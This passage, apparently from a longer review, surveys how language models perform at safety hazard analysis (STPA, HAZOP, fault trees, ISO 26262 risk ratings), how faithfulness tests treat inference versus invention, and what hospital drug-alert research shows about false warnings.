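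That is reasonable for an accident investigation, where investigators already know from the explosion which controls were inadequate. But in a search for unknown hazards, one box missing from the diagram could matter a lot. Leveson's diagram includes the catalyst supplier, for example, and a team that left it out would have had no prompt to ask how Shell would learn of a change in the pellets.

The team also has to decide where the system ends. Suppose the car rental company had used STPA on its anti-theft device. The command "disable the car" is unsafe in some contexts, and a team that asked when a car that hadn't been stolen might move with its engine off could have thought of tow trucks and ferries. No document about the device would have mentioned ferries, so someone would have had to know that the company's customers lived among islands and think of that during the analysis.

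Some hazards don't fit well into a control structure. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it doesn't usually show purely physical relationships, such as which parts are close together or how a fire would spread. The reaction at Moerdijk was one of these hazards, because it depended on which substances touched each other and how hot they were. The illustration could include "reaction producing gas" as a condition only because the accident had already happened.

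A team using STPA before 2014 might still have asked what could produce gas during the warm-up. Shell's experts would probably have answered that nothing could. To get any further, the team would have had to ask how the experts knew that, and then doubt the 1977 test.

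## Language models as hazard analysts

STPA takes a lot of writing even for a small system. If a system has 20 commands and each can be unsafe in four ways, a team may have to describe 80 unsafe control actions and, with four kinds of scenario for each, 320 scenarios. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) use this example in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* to explain why they want language models to do some of the work.

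Researchers have tested language models on STPA since 2023, and on FRAM, HAZOP, fault trees and the risk assessments that car makers carry out. We can learn little about interaction hazards from the models' scores unless we also know what the researchers showed the models and whether the scoring allowed credit for interactions that the input didn't state.

### STPA and FRAM

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) describes an early attempt to use ChatGPT for STPA. It covers two systems for which human experts had already published STPA results: automatic emergency braking in cars, and a system that adjusts customers' electricity use when the grid is under strain.

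They tried three ways of using ChatGPT. In the simplest, they gave it little more than the names of the system and the method. In the second, they prompted it one step at a time without checking its answers. In the third, experts examined each answer and used it to write the next prompt.

The single request produced some unsafe control actions that weren't on the experts' lists, but it missed some that were. Both step-by-step versions covered the experts' lists and added to them, and the version with expert input added the most. That version doesn't show what ChatGPT could do alone, because it drew on the experts' knowledge. The published lists may also have been in ChatGPT's training data.

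Qi and colleagues stopped at unsafe control actions, as the published analysis of emergency braking had, and left out the scenarios that explain them. This omission matters a lot for interaction hazards, because analysts ask how several working parts could together delay a command when they develop those scenarios. They can produce an entry like "the brake command comes too late" by applying the four standard types of unsafe control action to one command, without knowing how the parts affect one another.

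They also gave ChatGPT diagrams of the control structure at three levels of detail. The extra detail made no statistically significant difference to how many correct unsafe control actions it found, or to the share of its answers that were correct. ChatGPT may have made little use of the connections in the diagrams, but the simplest diagrams contained only five commands in total, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

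Raeisdanaei and colleagues did include scenarios. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, taken from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, along with a list of losses and hazards and some worked examples. Annotators who knew STPA rated 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of the 50 scenarios that GPT-4o produced as correct and useful.

The 49 is less impressive than it looks, because 22 of the scenarios were about hazards that didn't belong to the brakes. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". The list of hazards included some from other examples in the handbook, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant. The annotators rated all 22 scenarios as correct and useful.

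The five scenarios printed in the paper all start with something malfunctioning or breaking, such as the autopilot or a wing. None resembles the handbook's scenario for these brakes, in which anti-skid pulses mislead a working computer. GPT-4o had the diagram needed to look for such a scenario, but probably not the information about the pulses.

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and FRAM without human help. They report that the models "failed to use systems thinking" and did not follow up on their own earlier answers. The second failing is serious in STPA, where each step depends on the one before.

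Sujan and colleagues give an example of what a model can leave out. They asked Google's Bard to list the functions involved in an emergency scan at a hospital, from the request to the final report. Bard listed eight functions in the emergency and radiology departments, but none for moving the patient from one to the other. When the researchers pointed this out, Bard added three functions for the transfer.

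Bard described each department reasonably well but omitted the connection between them, and noticing the omission required knowing how patients move through a hospital. The researchers also told Bard to remove every orphan (an aspect of one function that isn't linked to any other function) from its FRAM analysis, but it left a considerable number. Newer models may well do better, since Bard was an early chatbot and the study explored ways of using it rather than scoring it.

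### HAZOP worksheets and fault trees

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model. Each model had to write a complete HAZOP worksheet, which the researchers compared with one an expert had prepared.

All four worksheets scored above 86 percent for similarity to the expert's, but only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios were valid when the researchers looked at their meaning. A worksheet can probably resemble an expert's because it covers the same deviations in the same vocabulary, even if its causes wouldn't lead to its consequences. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, so at those rates an engineer would have to pick out about 7 to 13 valid ones. The proposed safeguards were mostly procedures.

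Better prompts may help. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) split the hazard analysis of a portable water production system into several prompts with worked examples, and had people who knew the system review the results. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared models' hazard analyses and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. Both studies present the models as support for engineers, not replacements.

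In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked GPT-4 to generate fault trees from short descriptions of four systems: gas leak response, tank overfill protection, aircraft wheel brakes and aircraft cabin air supply. They ran each case 15 to 20 times and compared the results with human analyses. Correcting a typical answer took 5 to 10 attempts, and the answer could still be wrong afterwards.

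GPT-4 often confused AND with OR. The cabin air system has two air conditioning packs that must both work, so it fails if either pack fails. GPT-4 explained this correctly and then drew a tree in which both packs had to fail. Suppose that each pack independently fails on 1 flight in 100. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199,

or about 1 in 50. The chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, so the wrong tree makes the system look about 200 times safer than it is. In the gas leak system GPT-4 made the opposite mistake, and treated the failure of either sensor as if both had failed.

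A program like HiP-HOPS would not have corrected these mistakes, because it uses each AND and OR as written in the annotation. This limits the approach that worked for smart homes, in which a model supplies the facts and conventional software combines them.

Clegg and colleagues found that GPT-4 could trace a shared cause, such as a loss of power or hydraulics, up to larger failures. This is useful for interaction hazards, and the aircraft battery example shows how easily people miss such causes. But each system had a single short description, so GPT-4 didn't have to connect information from separate documents. Most people in the research group still preferred correcting its trees to drawing their own, because it saved time.

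### SAFARI

The largest test so far concerns cars. Under the international standard ISO 26262, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment early in a car's design. They describe what could happen if a function malfunctions in a given situation, then rate how badly people could be hurt (severity), how often the situation arises (exposure), and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability).

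A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. A fifth result, QM, means that ordinary quality management is enough.

Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, tried to automate as much of this process as possible and concluded that expert review remained crucial. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, provide 3,000 cases from real industrial projects for comparing models. Certified engineers produced the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case and agreed about 90 percent of the time, and a senior colleague resolved their disagreements.

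Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 cases of the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody requested. For each case, the model receives 11 facts, including the road, the weather, the speeds, the distance to other people, the malfunction and the resulting hazard for the vehicle. It has to describe the hazardous event and who is at risk, and then rate the risk. Each model was tested with two prompts. Both gave three similar cases as examples, and one also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

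They measured the ratings with macro-F1. For one class, such as ASIL B, precision is the share of the model's B ratings that are right, and recall is the share of real B cases that the model rates B. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose that 70 of 100 cases are QM and 10 each are A, B and C. A program that always answers QM is right 70 percent of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.7 = 0.82 for QM and 0 for each of the other classes, so its macro-F1 is 0.82 / 4 = 0.21.

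GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for ASIL, 0.261, and got 41.5 percent of the ratings right. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules for comparison. For example, the rules rate controllability, which has four levels from C0 (the easiest to control) to C3 (the hardest), as C2 if there is no driver or the other party is within the safe distance, and as C0 otherwise.

| Rating | Simple rules | Best model | Model setups that the rules beat, out of 18 |
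|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 |

Written reasoning made the ASIL errors more dangerous. The models rated 14.9 percent of the A, B and C cases as QM without it and 41.0 percent with it. Writing more evidently doesn't help when the task is to apply a standard the way engineers do, although one-number answers seemed to hold models back in the drug and date questions discussed earlier.

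The models did better at describing what could happen. Wu and colleagues call these descriptions plausible hazard narratives, but their quality was uneven. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 against the experts' versions, and its scores agreed well with those of certified engineers. Most models scored over 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of events was 0.200.

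Part of that low score may come from the experts' descriptions rather than the models. In one example, the expert's version has the car on a downhill road, and the paper counts the model's omission of the slope as an error. The scenario as printed gives an urban road, two speeds and a distance of 33 metres, but no slope, so the model had no way to know about it. The model did wrongly call the road straight.

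The ratings also contain assumptions. In another example, a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is slowing down from 40 kilometres an hour. The experts rated this easy to control, which gives ASIL B, while the model rated it hard to control, which gives ASIL D. At a steady 40 kilometres an hour, the car would cover that distance in about three seconds. The experts may well be right, since the car is already braking, but Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds also looked reasonable to the people who made it.

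SAFARI does not test whether a model can identify unstated interactions between components. The input includes both the malfunction and the hazard, so the model only has to work out what they would lead to on a particular road. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one malfunction doesn't cover the range of hazards in cars. Their results are better evidence about whether models can rate risks than about whether they can find hazards.

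### Applying STPA to the analysing tool

A tool that writes hazard analyses can contribute to an accident, for example by citing a standard that doesn't exist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore built an STPA tool around a language model and then used STPA to analyse the tool. They call this meta-STPA.

The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. So that thoroughness doesn't depend on the model, an ordinary program then creates an empty slot for each way each command could be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague words ("adequate", "timely"), unverified standards and overconfident claims. If any check finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer gives a written reason, but the engineer can always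 read the draft.

This design prevents a model from skipping a command, but the model still draws the control structure. If the model leaves out the ferry, the program creates no slots for it. Models also differed in how many unsafe control actions they produced. For three conventional systems, including an emergency brake and an infusion pump, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183 per system and GPT-4o averaged 45.

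The researchers also analyzed the tool itself as a system, whose controllers were the model, the automatic checks, the part that compares several models' answers, the export gate, and the engineer. They found hazards such as a report going out with unresolved errors, or a tampered system description that steers the analysis. One hazard came from an earlier version of the tool, which compared models' answers by their labels and reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Interface lists compared by label would have the same problem.

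From these hazards they derived eight principles for running such tools, in addition to 21 for writing the analysis. They then had models analyse the tool's description and searched the results for keywords matching each principle. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight principles for running the tools and 18 of the 21 for writing the analysis. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together covered three of the eight and 12 of the 21.

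The perfect score is weaker evidence than it could be, because the models had all 29 principles in their instructions. The same instructions produced almost none of the eight when the system was an emergency brake, so the models weren't just copying. The weaker pair covered more of the eight without any principles (4.7 on average over three runs) than with the full list (3.0). Models can therefore find some of these hazards from the description, but it is hard to know how much the instructions contributed to the stronger pair's result.

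The same doubt applies to a second test, on a tool that reviews computer code. The tool's description never mentions audit logs, fixed model versions or hostile instructions hidden in the input, and the two Claude models raised all three. This is the closest any of these studies came to crediting a model with hazards missing from the system's description, but the models had also read other material.

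Tetteh and colleagues also varied the length of the description while keeping the components the same. Analyses of a 490-word version covered all eight principles, and those of a 66-word version covered four. The short version left out the part that compares models' answers, and the analysis missed the related hazard, as we would expect from a summary that drops a component. But analyses of a 227-word version covered only three principles, and longer analyses contain more keywords anyway, so length does not fully explain the differences.

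A separate experiment used 20 trick requests designed to make the model invent citations, skip types of unsafe control action or sound too certain. The 21 principles raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. The improvement is large, but it shows only that the model wrote more carefully, not that it identified the right hazards. Practising safety engineers have not yet scored the tool's work, and the researchers consider this the most important remaining check.

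People have also used STPA on AI systems themselves. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss.

### Hazards that the experts missed

Most of these studies treat an expert's list as the right answer. Suppose a plant has 12 real hazards and the expert listed 10 of them. One model lists eight of those 10, plus the two the expert missed. Another lists the same eight, plus two that don't exist. Measured against the expert's list, both have 80 percent precision and 80 percent recall, even though the first model found 10 of the 12 real hazards with no false positives and the second found eight with two false positives.

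An expert's list of hazards is likely to omit interaction hazards. If Leveson is right that HAZOP rests on incomplete assumptions about accidents, a model's analysis that matched an expert's HAZOP perfectly would omit the same hazards.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which hazards lead to which losses in five of the handbook's examples, 75 hazard-loss pairs in all, and graded its answers against the handbook's links. GPT-4o found all of those links and suggested nine more, which counted as errors. On closer inspection, the researchers found that some of the nine were correct. For instance, GPT-4o linked unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with injury to a patient or non-patient, a link the handbook omits.

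Some studies avoid a fixed list by having people judge each answer, which at least allows for new hazards:

| Study | What counted as right | Could a hazard that the experts hadn't listed earn credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Experts' judgement of each answer | Yes, if they recognized it |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues, scenarios | Annotators' judgement of each answer | Yes, if they recognized it |
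| Lee and colleagues, similarity | One expert's worksheet | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Experts' description and ratings of each case | No |
| Tetteh and colleagues, coverage | Keywords for 29 principles | No |

Judges may reject a real hazard if they believe it is impossible. If a model had told Shell's engineers in 2013 that ethylbenzene might react with the catalyst pellets, they could well have marked the warning as incorrect, because the company thought it had ruled this out in 1977.

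Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that no benchmark can fully solve this. Siddique defines the quality of an analysis as the number of safety issues found divided by the number that exist, and points out that nobody can verify that an analysis is complete before the system is in use. Experts also disagree for good reasons. Five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees of the same system, so a model's score depends on whose tree the researchers chose.

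Siddique also worries that people who read a model's list first will search less widely. Suppose a model finds half the hazards in a system, and an engineer working separately would find 60 percent of the rest. Together they find 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 percent. If the engineer reads the model's list first, spends most of the day checking it and finds only 30 percent of the rest, they find 65 percent. These figures are invented, and Siddique's own estimates of the effect come from a mathematical model, not from measurements of safety engineers. But the engineer can avoid the problem with little extra effort by doing an independent analysis before looking at the model's.

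Even then, the engineer and the model may miss the same hazards, particularly if both learned from the same literature.

### The missing experiment

To test whether a model can infer an interaction hazard, researchers need a right answer that doesn't depend on what experts believed. An accident provides one, as the hydrogen fire at the fertilizer plant did. But a model's training data may include reports of any published accident. If a current model "predicts" the Moerdijk explosion from the two data sheets, it could be repeating the investigation's findings.

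The hazard therefore has to be known but unpublished. An experiment could go like this:

1. Find systems in which somebody has demonstrated an interaction hazard without publishing it. Companies' internal records of near misses could supply some. Researchers could also build small systems, such as a simulated plant, and run them to confirm the hazard.
2. Collect one document for each component, written by people who didn't know about the hazard.
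3. Make a safe twin of each system by changing one fact in one document. In the hospital example, the twin's backup would run at 3 a.m. instead of 2 a.m.
4. Ask a model for an overview of each system. In different runs, give it the full documents, a separate summary of each, summaries with interface lists, or the full documents with instructions for STPA or FRAM.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which run an answer came from check whether it names the right components, the conditions and the loss.

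Some runs should include a direct question about hazards and others shouldn't, since models identify more when asked. One run could use the approach in *ARGOS* (2026), a system for robots. *ARGOS* reasons from the attributes of things to hazards that need several factors at once, whereas the earlier tools it criticizes start from a fixed list of functions and look up known risks. At Moerdijk, this would mean comparing a liquid that reacts with oxidisers and a pellet that is an oxidiser.

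Safe twins of the hazardous cases would show whether a model detects the hazard or flags everything. They would also show whether the input contains enough information to decide, since no model can get both cases right if their inputs are identical but require opposite answers. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) proposes auditing inputs this way for models that handle commands to industrial controllers.

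If the summaries for the hospital and its twin both say "copies the patient database every night", any model will treat the two hospitals alike. That failure is due to the summaries, which omit the backup times. With the full documents, the researchers could swap the two backup times and see whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the model was given the necessary fact and didn't use it.

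The experiment could be small and still be informative. If a model found none of 20 hazards, its true success rate would very probably be below 14 percent, because a model with that success rate would miss all 20 only about 5 percent of the time. Comparing two methods that both succeed fairly often would take many more systems.

None of the studies above did this, and a search found only partial matches. There may be others, especially among tests based on past accidents or on software features that interfere with each other. The drug interaction test has the right structure, with a separate description of each drug, but the interactions were already in a public database.

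*SayDo* (2026) comes closest in its design. It has eleven robot tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen, in which otherwise harmless instructions become dangerous because of something else in the model's input. The clue may be in the laboratory's sample records, on a label, in the layout of the room, or in what the robot has just done. The other material, such as household notes, is mundane and doesn't mention the danger. As with a set of component documents, the model has to connect two things that nobody has connected for it. But deciding whether to carry out one task is easier than searching a thousand documents for a hazard that may not be there.

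The main practical obstacle is obtaining hazards to use as test cases. Siddique notes that companies usually keep their incident databases closed because of liability and intellectual property. Researchers who gained access would have to keep the test cases private, since a later model could learn the answers from the published results.

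## Telling an inferred hazard from an invented one

The researchers in the experiment described above would know which hazards were real, but an engineer who gets a warning from a language model usually doesn't. If the warning is that two components are dangerous together, and neither component's document mentions the danger, the model may have inferred it or invented it. Searching the documents for the warning can't show which, because it will be missing in both cases.

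Researchers call made-up statements hallucinations. They usually look for them in a summary by testing its faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports every statement. This test catches inventions, but it can also count a correct inference as an error.

### How faithfulness tests treat an inference

One common type of test compares a summary with its source one sentence at a time. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes one such test, FactCC, which classifies each sentence as either following from the source or not. It therefore gives a correct inference that relies on outside knowledge the same label as an invention.

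Newer tests often use a language model as the judge, with strict instructions. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence counts as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially implies every claim in it, and the judge has to reject doubtful sentences. The judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) checks summaries of financial texts for ten kinds of hallucination, including causes that the source doesn't give and conclusions that go beyond the text. It judges each summary twice, and the summary fails if either judgment finds a problem. In *AgenticSum* (2026), which summarizes patients' notes, the instructions for finding hallucinations forbid using clinical knowledge or plausible inference.

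These rules suit their purpose, since a doctor who reads a summary of a patient's notes may not want a diagnosis that no colleague made. But suppose two summaries of a chemical plant's documents have 20 sentences each. One only restates the documents and scores 100 percent. The other uses one sentence to describe a real interaction hazard and scores 95 percent. A developer who chose between models by this score would pick the one that missed the hazard.

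Telling a model not to make things up can also stop it from drawing conclusions. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, hid invented facts in Balzac's novels and asked four models from 2025 about them, including some questions that required drawing a conclusion from those facts. When the text was as long as ChatGPT-5-mini could take, telling it not to make things up raised its score for avoiding fabrication from 73 to 90 percent, but its correct inferences fell from 88 to 68 percent. The other three models' inference scores changed by at most two points, so the effect on inference depends a lot on the model.

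### Tests that allow some inference

Some recent tests are more lenient. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tells its judge to distinguish details missing from the reference answer from details that contradict it. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow a sentence to combine several parts of a text and draw reasonable implications, if the original meaning explicitly supports them.

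Tests for longer research reports differ in how they handle several sources. The one in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) checks a claim separately against each source it cites, so a joint implication can fail even if the sources together prove it. *CompareDR* (2026) lets sources support a claim jointly but forbids the judge to fill in missing premises, which excludes conclusions that need a linking rule. Here is how such rules, taken literally, would treat four statements about the two drug labels from earlier:

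| Statement | Each source separately | Sources together, no added premises | Reasonable inference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first drug blocks enzyme E | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The first drug blocks the enzyme that clears the second | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| The second drug can build up in the body | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| The second drug will reach three times its usual level | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

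*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating valid inference from fabrication, and the last column follows its approach. In the study, a language model wrote notes on 100 conversations between doctors and patients, and two judges assessed the notes. The first, a literal judge, flagged any claim that nobody had stated in the conversation. The second could look up medical terms in a database and accept paraphrases and conclusions that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, but it still had to reject any drug, dose or test with no basis in the conversation.

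The literal judge flagged 35.2 percent of claims as hallucinations on average, the second judge 9.1 percent, and human annotators 10.4 percent. One claim that only the literal judge flagged was about a patient with a penicillin allergy who might have a stomach infection. The note recommended treatment without penicillin if the test came back positive. The doctor hadn't said so, but the standard treatment includes a form of penicillin, and connecting that fact to the allergy could prevent harm.

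The second judge may be too generous, however. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress", which reads like a doctor's observation, although nobody in the conversation had said it. The printed note also gives the patient a smoking history of 15 pack-years, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, but the patient had said only that he smoked for about 15 years. The paper's breakdown of judged claims doesn't mention the pack-year figure.

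The second judge and the annotators may also have flagged different claims, even though their averages were similar, at 9.1 and 10.4 percent. The researchers work for Augnito, a medical software company, and nobody seems to have tried the method on engineering documents.

In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) suggest labelling each statement with the kind of support it has, such as quotation, deduction, or deduction that depends on an assumption. For a hazard warning, this would be more useful than "supported" or "unsupported", because readers could see which statements to examine. Sarkar and colleagues haven't built or tested such labels yet. They point out that almost any inference can be described as having an unstated premise, so people may disagree about which label to use.

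*Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation* (2025) separately scores whether an answer stays within the sources, reaches the right conclusion and reasons soundly. A sound inference from outside knowledge could therefore score badly only on staying within the sources. But scoring the conclusion requires a known answer, and SAFARI also used known answers to score models' descriptions of hazardous events. An unknown hazard has no such answer, so even the best of these tests can show that a warning is reasonable but not that it is true.

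### False alarms among 19,900 pairs

A model that checks many combinations can produce mostly false warnings even if it is right about nearly every combination. Take a system with 200 components. The number of pairs is

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900.

Suppose that ten of these pairs are really hazardous. A model detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless pairs. It then gives 9 correct warnings and 0.01 × 19,890 ≈ 199 false ones, so the share of warnings that are correct is

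9 / (9 + 199) ≈ 4 percent.

For half the warnings to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about one harmless pair in 2,200.

Even 1 percent may be optimistic. In the drug interaction test described earlier, 89 percent of the pairs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged were correct, but half of all pairs in that test had a recorded interaction. Since Claude found 27 percent of those, it must have flagged about 3.3 percent of the others. At the same rates, it would give about 3 correct warnings and 660 false ones for the 200 components. (Finding hazards in a plant is a different task, so this only shows how much the result depends on how rare hazards are.)

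Restricting the search to components that share an interface helps a lot. If each component shares an interface with six others, only 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 pairs remain. For groups of three, the model could consider only those in which one component shares an interface with both of the others, which leaves at most 200 × 15 = 3,000. The table assumes ten real hazards in each row, all of them within the restricted search:

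| Combinations checked | Number | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 19,900 | 9 | 199 | 4% |
| Pairs that share an interface | 600 | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| All triples | 1,313,400 | 9 | 13,134 | 0.07% |
| Triples linked by interfaces | 3,000 | 9 | 30 | 23% |

The gain depends on a complete list of interfaces. If the list omits how two of the ten hazardous pairs interact, the model will find about seven hazards instead of nine. The share of warnings that are correct would fall only from 60 to 55 percent, so the engineers probably wouldn't notice the omission.

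A list of warnings can be worth reading even if only 4 percent of them are correct. If each warning takes two hours to check, 208 warnings take 416 hours, or about 46 hours for each real hazard. That is a small effort compared with the damage from a reactor explosion. But the estimate holds only if the engineer examines the two-hundredth warning as carefully as the first.

### What doctors do with weak warnings

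Hospitals have tried something similar for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software compares it with the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if two of them may interact. The doctor can usually override the alert.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of drug-drug interaction alerts. Clinicians override an estimated 79.8 percent of them, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. Many overrides are justified, for example because the doctor already plans to monitor the patient. But the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent.

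Drug allergy alerts can perform even worse. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9 percent. Only 9.7 percent of the alerts were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and in 70 percent of cases the patient had received the drug before. Prescribers overrode 98.5 percent of alerts even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often anticipate false alerts and click on a meaningless reason for overriding them.

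In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) caution that an override rate doesn't measure whether doctors have learned from weak alerts to ignore strong ones. Doctors may override one type of alert because they misjudge that particular risk, in which case showing fewer alerts might not help. Ray, Wilson and colleagues found a working definition of alert fatigue in only one of the 22 reviews they examined. They would look for a lasting fall in appropriate responses, which requires knowing how the same people responded at first.

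There is better evidence that more selective alerts get more attention. *Tackling alert fatigue with a semi-automated clinical decision support system* (Dahmke, Fiumefreddo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Swiss hospital used software that takes doses and laboratory values into account. The software sent the clearest errors straight to doctors, and pharmacists reviewed most of the rest. Only 27 percent of 10,556 alerts reached a doctor, and doctors accepted 72.4 percent of those with a known outcome.

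Only 2.1 percent of the alerts the pharmacists assessed were technically wrong, but another 64 percent, though correct, didn't matter for that patient. So the 4 percent calculated above could overstate the share of warnings that are useful, since a real hazard may be trivial or already under control.

In a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, patients received 12 percent fewer high-risk drug combinations when doctors saw alerts only for those combinations. Four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so part of the improvement may have come from having any alerts at all.

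Alerts also stop more prescriptions when they require a response. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied alerts about all kinds of prescription problems at a Shanghai hospital. Reminders that doctors could ignore stopped 0.99 percent of the prescriptions. Warnings that required a revision or a written reason stopped 54.2 percent, and alerts that blocked the prescription until the doctor changed it stopped 96.91 percent. The last figure is high mostly because doctors had no choice, and the three levels probably covered different kinds of problem.

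*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Drug interaction alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The estimated effect on harm is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a moderate increase in harm.

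### What a checkable warning contains

An engineer can dismiss a false warning much faster if it shows how the model reached its conclusion. The warning should quote the sentence it relies on in each document, state any linking rule, describe the expected sequence of events and propose a test that could prove it wrong. For the hospital's backup program and infusion pumps, it might look like this:

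| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Sentence in the backup document | "The program locks the patient database for ten minutes at 2 a.m. every night." |
| Sentence in the pump document | "The pump requests new dose limits at 2 a.m. and keeps the old limits if it gets no reply." |
| Linking rule | A locked database doesn't answer requests to read it. |
| Expected sequence | A doctor lowers a limit during the day. At 2 a.m. the pump gets no reply. The next day it allows a dose above the new limit. |
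| Test | Lower a limit for a spare pump in the evening and read the pump's limit at 3 a.m. If it has changed, the warning is wrong. |

The linking rule needs the closest checking because neither document supports it. Some databases let other programs read them during a backup and block only changes. An engineer who knows that the hospital's database works this way can quickly reject the warning. If the engineer doesn't know, an overnight test can check it.

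A test can refute a predicted hazard only if it reproduces the expected sequence of events. Shell's 1977 test used fully immersed pellets, so it could not have refuted a warning about dry, hot ones. Such a warning should still have mentioned the 1977 result and explained why it might not apply, since a reviewer will want to know about evidence against it.

Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, propose a similar record for medical devices. The record links each statement to its evidence and lists the reasoning, assumptions and any doubts, followed by the reviewer's decision. In their example, new software may delay the alarm that sounds when an infusion pump's tube is blocked. The record includes the assumption that staff rely on this alarm, so a reviewer can ask whether they do.

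Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to compare such records with plain model output, using unpublished cases and measuring how long experts take to review them. So far, there is little direct evidence that traceable sources help people review hazards. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* reports that engineers can check structured lists faster than long prose, but it describes the developer's own tool and gives no measurements. The Swiss alerts included the facts that triggered them, a short explanation and a recommended action, and doctors found them easy to understand. Their high acceptance rate is encouraging, but it may partly be because pharmacists had removed most of the irrelevant alerts.

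### Sources that give false confidence

Sources can also make a bad warning more convincing, and some sources don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 47 percent of the computer science references from GPT-4 and 77 percent of those from a small Llama 2 model were made up. Those models are old, and an engineer who has the component documents can easily catch invented sources with a simple program that checks whether each quoted sentence appears in the document named.

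Citations to real sources that don't support the claim are harder to catch. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes this as a common failure of AI research agents, whose search tools find passages on a similar subject rather than passages that support the claim. A warning about the two drugs could quote both labels accurately and still get the first drug's effect on enzyme E backwards. Like the automatic checks in the meta-STPA tool, a program that confirms the quotations would not detect this error.

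A report can also get a good overall score when its warning hasn't been checked. *DEER* (2025) sorts the claims in a report into six types and compares only three of them with outside evidence. The other three include claims that nobody can verify from a source. If an inferred hazard fell into one of those three types, the report could get full marks for accuracy even though nobody had checked the hazard, its most important claim.

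Sarkar and colleagues worry that readers who see the label "supported" will stop asking how a source supports the claim. They cite a survey in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, although a survey can't show which caused the other. Two accurate quotations in a hazard warning could easily persuade a busy engineer to accept the rule that links them. One precaution is to have the engineer approve or reject the rule separately, before seeing the model's conclusion.
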